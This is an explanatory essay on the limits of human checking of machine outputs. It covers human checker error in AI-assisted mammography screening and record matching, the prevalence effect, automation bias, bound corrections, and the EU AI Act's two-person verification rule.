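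MASAI compared two ways of working using real radiologists, so its results include their mistakes and their reactions to the AI. It gave no guarantee of any particular sensitivity, but the comparison needs no assumption about how cancer rates vary with the score. The trial tested only one threshold, in one programme, with one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists. A clinic moving the threshold from 10 to 9.5 would have no trial result to rely on, whereas a method like Geifman and El-Yaniv's can calculate a bound for any limit the user chooses.

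### When the incoming cases change

A guarantee for a fixed pool stays valid because the items don't change, but it doesn't cover new items. A company that labels 300,000 pairs of records and then receives another 100,000 has to sample the new ones.

When cases arrive in a stream, the guarantee can fail without any visible sign. Suppose 95 per cent of the cases that a machine answers are familiar, with an error rate of 0.5 per cent, and the other 5 per cent are unusual, with an error rate of 10 per cent. The overall error rate is just under 1 per cent. If unusual cases grow to 20 per cent of those answered, the overall rate rises to 2.4 per cent, although the model and the threshold haven't changed. The confidence scores may not fall, because they were already too high for the unusual cases.

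The expert's accuracy can also change. If human accuracy on surgery cases fell from 96 to 78 per cent, perhaps because the doctor was tired or a less experienced colleague took over, the machine would be more accurate on those cases, at 80 per cent. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses this problem.

A small shift occurred in MASAI itself. Transpara's makers had calibrated it to give each score to about a tenth of mammograms, but only 7.2 per cent of the women in the trial got a 10. In a population where 15 per cent got a 10, the same threshold would require about twice as many second readings. The precision of callbacks also depends on how common cancer is. If it were half as common and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, about 18 per cent of the women called back would have cancer, instead of 30.5 per cent.

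The software changes faster than trials can evaluate it. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara and finished enrolling women in 2022, but its results on interval cancers came out in January 2026. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared that version with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that screening had detected, up from 87.1 per cent, and to 44.5 per cent of interval cancers, down from 45.0 per cent. It looks about as good or better, but a comparison on old images can't show how radiologists would respond to the new scores.

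A new trial in England is set to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The same problem will arise there if the software changes before the results are in.

Lång and colleagues plan to keep the trial's mammograms so that researchers can test later versions of the software on them, and they write that clinics will need to monitor the software in use. But monitoring interval cancers is slow. At MASAI's rate, a programme that screens 20,000 women a year would have about 31 interval cancers. A 20 per cent rise would add six, which is about the same as the ordinary variation from year to year.

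A clinic could check sooner whether single readers had begun to miss more cancers by giving a random sample of the lower-scoring mammograms a second reading. But radiologists detected only about one cancer per thousand women in that group, so a sample of 5,000 women would include about five detectable cancers, too few to show whether the miss rate had risen.

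## When the person who checks is wrong

HUMO, r-HUMO and most of the other bounds described so far assume the checker is always right. When positives are rare, a checker who is right 99 per cent of the time can still ruin the finished labelling.

On Abt-Buy, with precision and recall targets both set at 0.95, r-HUMO has a person inspect 15.85 per cent of the pool, or about 49,600 pairs. At most 1,085 of these are matches, so at least 48,500 are not. If the person wrongly accepts 1 per cent of the non-matches, the labelling will include about 485 false matches.

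| | Machine's first labels | After perfect checking | After checking with 1% false acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| True matches found | 713 | 1,032 | 1,032 |
| False matches | 40 | 33 | 518 |
| Missed matches | 372 | 53 | 53 |
| Precision | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| Recall | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The person has spent about 410 hours checking, at half a minute per pair, and total errors have risen from 412 to 571. To keep precision at 0.95, the person could wrongly accept only about one non-match in 2,250.

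The checker's mistakes lower precision far less on DBLP-Scholar. At the same targets, a person inspects about 6,700 pairs, so a 1 per cent error rate adds at most 67 false matches to more than 5,000 true ones. Precision would stay above 0.96.

The Abt-Buy calculation assumes that the person checks the same pairs as before, but the person's errors would also distort r-HUMO's estimates. If the person wrongly accepted 1 per cent of the non-matches in the subsets used to fit the curve, the roughly 300,000 rejected pairs would seem to contain about 3,000 extra matches. The person would have to check nearly the whole pool to find 95 per cent of these, and precision would be about 0.27. This is probably too pessimistic, because people rarely confuse products with nothing in common, and most mistakes would involve lookalikes such as the two Linksys switches.

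### Does human error only lower the ceiling?

Hou and colleagues say that they assume a perfect checker for simplicity and that HUMO doesn't depend on this assumption, because a user can include human errors in the bounds. With those errors included, if the person does better than the machine, the best guarantee is no better than the person's performance on the review zone.

The example doesn't fit this description well. A ceiling set by the person's accuracy would be 0.99, well above the finished labelling's precision of 0.67. The person's own precision is only about 0.40, because they accepted roughly 320 true matches and 485 false ones. The finished labelling exceeds that figure because the machine accepted most of the matches itself.

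The condition that the person is more accurate than the machine also fails. The machine had mislabelled only about 330 of the inspected pairs, or 0.7 per cent, so it was more accurate on them than the person was.

Human error limits what the system can achieve, and the limit gets lower as the person reads more non-matches. On Abt-Buy, the same error rate would give a precision of about 0.79 with both targets at 0.85, and 0.67 with both at 0.95.

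### Rare targets are easy to miss

People also miss matches, and they may miss more when matches are rare. Psychologists have studied this prevalence effect mainly in visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) report in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that making targets rarer can raise the miss rate from 10 per cent to 30 or 40 per cent.

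The meta-analysis combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison had one set of searches in which about half the trials contained a target and another in which 1 to 30 per cent did, usually 2 to 5 per cent. When targets were rare, people required much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to distinguish targets from other items barely changed.

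A person who applies a stricter threshold for reporting a target misses more targets but raises fewer false alarms. In the standard model of such decisions, suppose a person misses 10 per cent of targets and wrongly reports 10 per cent of non-targets. If they became strict enough to miss 30 per cent of targets, they would wrongly report only about 2 per cent of non-targets.

The average shift may be an overestimate, because smaller studies found larger effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect, not just novices. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) links the misses to lapses of attention, based on an experiment with 60 people.

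The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a series of experiments on seven remedies, including slower responses and two people searching together. The only one that helped was inserting short periods with many targets and telling people whether their answers were right, but it also increased false alarms.

On Abt-Buy, at most 2.2 per cent of the pairs that r-HUMO sends to a person are matches. If the person missed 30 per cent of the matches that a perfect checker would have added, recall would fall from 0.95 to about 0.86.

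However, comparing two product records differs from searching an image, and a checker seldom learns whether an answer was right. Caruso and colleagues found a smaller effect without such feedback. In some categorisation experiments without feedback, the effect reversed, and people included more items in a category as it became rarer. On Abt-Buy, this reversal would be worse than missing matches, since even a few extra acceptances per thousand would greatly reduce precision.

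### Showing the machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. It matters here because many labelling tools show the machine's label to the person who has to correct it.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. The researchers wrote the suggested figures themselves but presented them as an AI's. Workers corrected 82 per cent of figures with a wrong digit and about 77 per cent of those taken from the wrong year or category. They corrected only 31 per cent when spotting the error required understanding the reporting rules.

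Workers with a more favourable view of AI caught fewer errors, and a bonus for accuracy made no clear difference. When workers were asked to supply the correct figure for each suggestion they rejected, they rejected fewer suggestions, whether correct or incorrect. Similarly, people checking matches in entity resolution could accept fewer of them if accepting a match meant extra work, such as merging the two records.

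Every worker in this experiment saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many of the mistakes the suggestions caused. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) included a control group that saw none. Its 410 annotators assigned themes to quotations from community discussions, and five people labelled each quotation. Those who saw a language model's suggestions were no faster, but most were more confident, and their labels moved towards the model's. When the researchers used these labels to grade the model, its measured performance rose significantly. The choice of theme was partly a matter of opinion, so suggestions may influence people less when they check product matches.

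Checkers' mistakes are a serious problem for any bound based on a checked sample. Suppose a D+ zone has a true precision of 0.90, and a checker who sees the machine's labels catches only 31 per cent of the wrong ones. The zone will seem to have a precision of 0.97. With a large enough sample it will pass a target of 0.95, and a still larger sample will only make the false result look more certain.

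The simplest precaution is to hide the machine's label and mix pairs from D− and D+, so that the checker can't guess the label from the order. *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026) describes a compromise for grading AI applications, in which reviewers see a model's suggested label but must choose one from the full list instead of clicking "approve". *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) points out that when only the doubtful items are highlighted in image labelling, people may stop inspecting everything else.

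### Correcting the bounds

A user who knows the checker's error rates can correct for them. Let a be the share of non-matches that the checker wrongly accepts and b the share of matches that they wrongly reject. If they inspect n pairs and accept A of them, the estimated number of matches among the n pairs is

M = (A − a·n) / (1 − a − b).

About (1 − b)·M of the accepted pairs are true matches. The estimates of precision and recall then become

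precision = (matches in D+ + (1 − b)·M) / (|D+| + A)

recall = (matches in D+ + (1 − b)·M) / (matches in D+ + M + matches in D−).

To get a lower bound, the user takes the least favourable values the evidence allows. The subsets used to fit the curve need the same correction.

It is hard to measure a, the share of non-matches the checker wrongly accepts, precisely enough. Suppose the checker accepts 800 of the 49,600 pairs and never rejects a match. If a is 1 per cent, about 307 of the 800 are true matches, but the number is about 406 if a is 0.8 per cent and about 207 if a is 1.2 per cent. Narrowing a down to even this range would take a test on about 10,000 known non-matches, or another 83 hours of work.

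Measuring b takes less time. Mixing 500 known matches into the queue would take about four hours and, if the miss rate were 30 per cent, would estimate it to within about four percentage points. The planted matches would have to be as hard to recognise as the real ones, though.

Learning to defer also accounts for human error, but it does so when choosing who should answer. Correcting the bounds afterwards makes the stated precision more accurate, but removing false matches requires someone to check the pairs again.

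### What a second opinion costs

A second person could check only the 800 or so pairs that the first person accepted. This would take less than seven hours, whereas checking all 49,600 pairs again would double the work. If the second person also wrongly accepts 1 per cent of non-matches, and the two make mistakes independently, only about five of the 485 false matches would remain and precision would return to nearly 0.97.

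But a match now needs two acceptances, so more true matches are lost. If the second person rejects 10 per cent of the true matches they check, recall falls from 0.95 to 0.92. Finding matches that the first person missed takes far more work, because they are scattered among the 48,800 pairs that person rejected.

A majority vote, in which two people read everything and a third settles their disagreements, reduces both kinds of error. It would bring the total to just over 100,000 checks.

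All these savings depend on the checkers making mistakes independently. If half of the 485 false matches were pairs that would fool anyone, a second check would leave about 240 of them, and precision would reach only 0.79. *Counting Under Disagreement* (Koomullil, 2026) gives an example of errors that were far from independent, although they were made by machines rather than people. Three language models classified the stated purposes of grants to American universities. On 3.8 per cent of the sampled texts, all three differed from the human reference label, compared with the 0.2 per cent expected from independent errors.

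### How often careful readers agree

Koomullil also had three people read 651 of the grant descriptions and decide whether each described research, something else, or was unclear. They worked separately from the same written rules and saw no machine labels. On the simpler question of whether a text described research or not, all three agreed on 77 per cent of the texts. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.51 and 0.64 for each pair of readers. One reader labelled 150 of the texts again some weeks later and changed a quarter of the labels.

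The three readers then discussed the 152 texts on which they had split. Their joint decisions differed from the original majority on 53 of them, about a third. The estimated research funding could change by $3.93 billion depending on which reader's labels the study used. That is 2.7 times the width of the sampling interval, so a confidence interval that covers only sampling error would have missed most of this uncertainty.

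Repeated labelling can take a lot of work even for a small sample. *Dear Algo* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked whether posts on Meta's Threads matched what users had asked to see. Three people rated each of 300 cases and were unanimous on only 118. Another person settled 178 of the rest, and the other four lacked enough evidence. The 296 usable labels took 1,078 ratings, or 3.6 per label. The sample deliberately included many borderline cases, so agreement on ordinary posts would probably be higher.

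Requiring agreement also leaves more items undecided. Guan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *VERDICT*, measured this with four programs that read drawings of molecules. Requiring at least two programs to agree produced accepted readings for 81.7 per cent of the images, with a precision of 88.8 per cent. Requiring three raised precision to 98.5 per cent but reduced coverage to 52.1 per cent.

With several readers, a user can estimate error rates without knowing the right answers. The Dawid–Skene method, which Koomullil used in supplementary analyses, as did Wang and colleagues, starts with provisional answers, such as the majority vote. It uses these to estimate each reader's error rates, gives the more reliable readers more weight, updates the answers and repeats. But in its basic form, the method assumes that readers make mistakes independently. If they all make the same mistake, it treats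 that mistake as the right answer.

People probably agree more often on product matches than on the items in these studies, since a model number often settles the question. But r-HUMO on Abt-Buy needs the person checking to make fewer than one false acceptance in 2,000. Studies in which readers disagree on a fifth of the items give little reason to assume such accuracy without testing it.

### Two people for every identification

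Some rules require a person to check every decision of a certain kind, however high the machine's confidence. One example is Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act, which applies to remote biometric identification. The European Commission's *Recital 17* describes this as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database. The definition would cover matching faces in a crowd against a watch list, but it excludes verification, such as unlocking a phone with its owner's face.

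The European Commission's *Article 14* requires at least two people to have "separately verified and confirmed" an identification made by a remote biometric system before an organisation acts on it. Both must have the necessary competence, training and authority. The requirement doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. These are some of the most likely uses of the technology, so the exception could remove much of the rule's effect.

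The rule is not yet in force. An amendment adopted this year postponed the requirements for this class of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives the same date.

The two checks may be less independent than "separately" suggests. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73* says one of the two people may be the system's operator, and that it could be enough for the system to log their separate verifications automatically. The article doesn't require hiding the first person's answer from the second. It does require that the people overseeing a system be able to remain aware of automation bias, but being aware of the bias doesn't show how often they resist it.

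Suppose a system makes 1,000 identifications, 50 of them wrong. Two people check each one, and each person confirms one in five of the wrong identifications. If their mistakes are independent, they both confirm two of the wrong identifications. If the second person always follows the first, they both confirm ten. The organisation pays for 2,000 checks in either case, and its logs could look much the same.

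A more accurate system could also make each check less reliable. Caruso and colleagues cite a face-matching experiment in which people missed mismatched faces more often when they were rare, but only if they received feedback on their answers. Here, missing a mismatch means confirming the system's incorrect match.

Where it applies, the two-person rule ensures that nobody faces action based on an identification that only a machine has approved. r-HUMO doesn't protect individual pairs in this way, because the machine accepts many pairs that no person has seen. The two-person rule doesn't improve recall, because nobody checks the faces that the system failed to match, and it doesn't set a maximum error rate.
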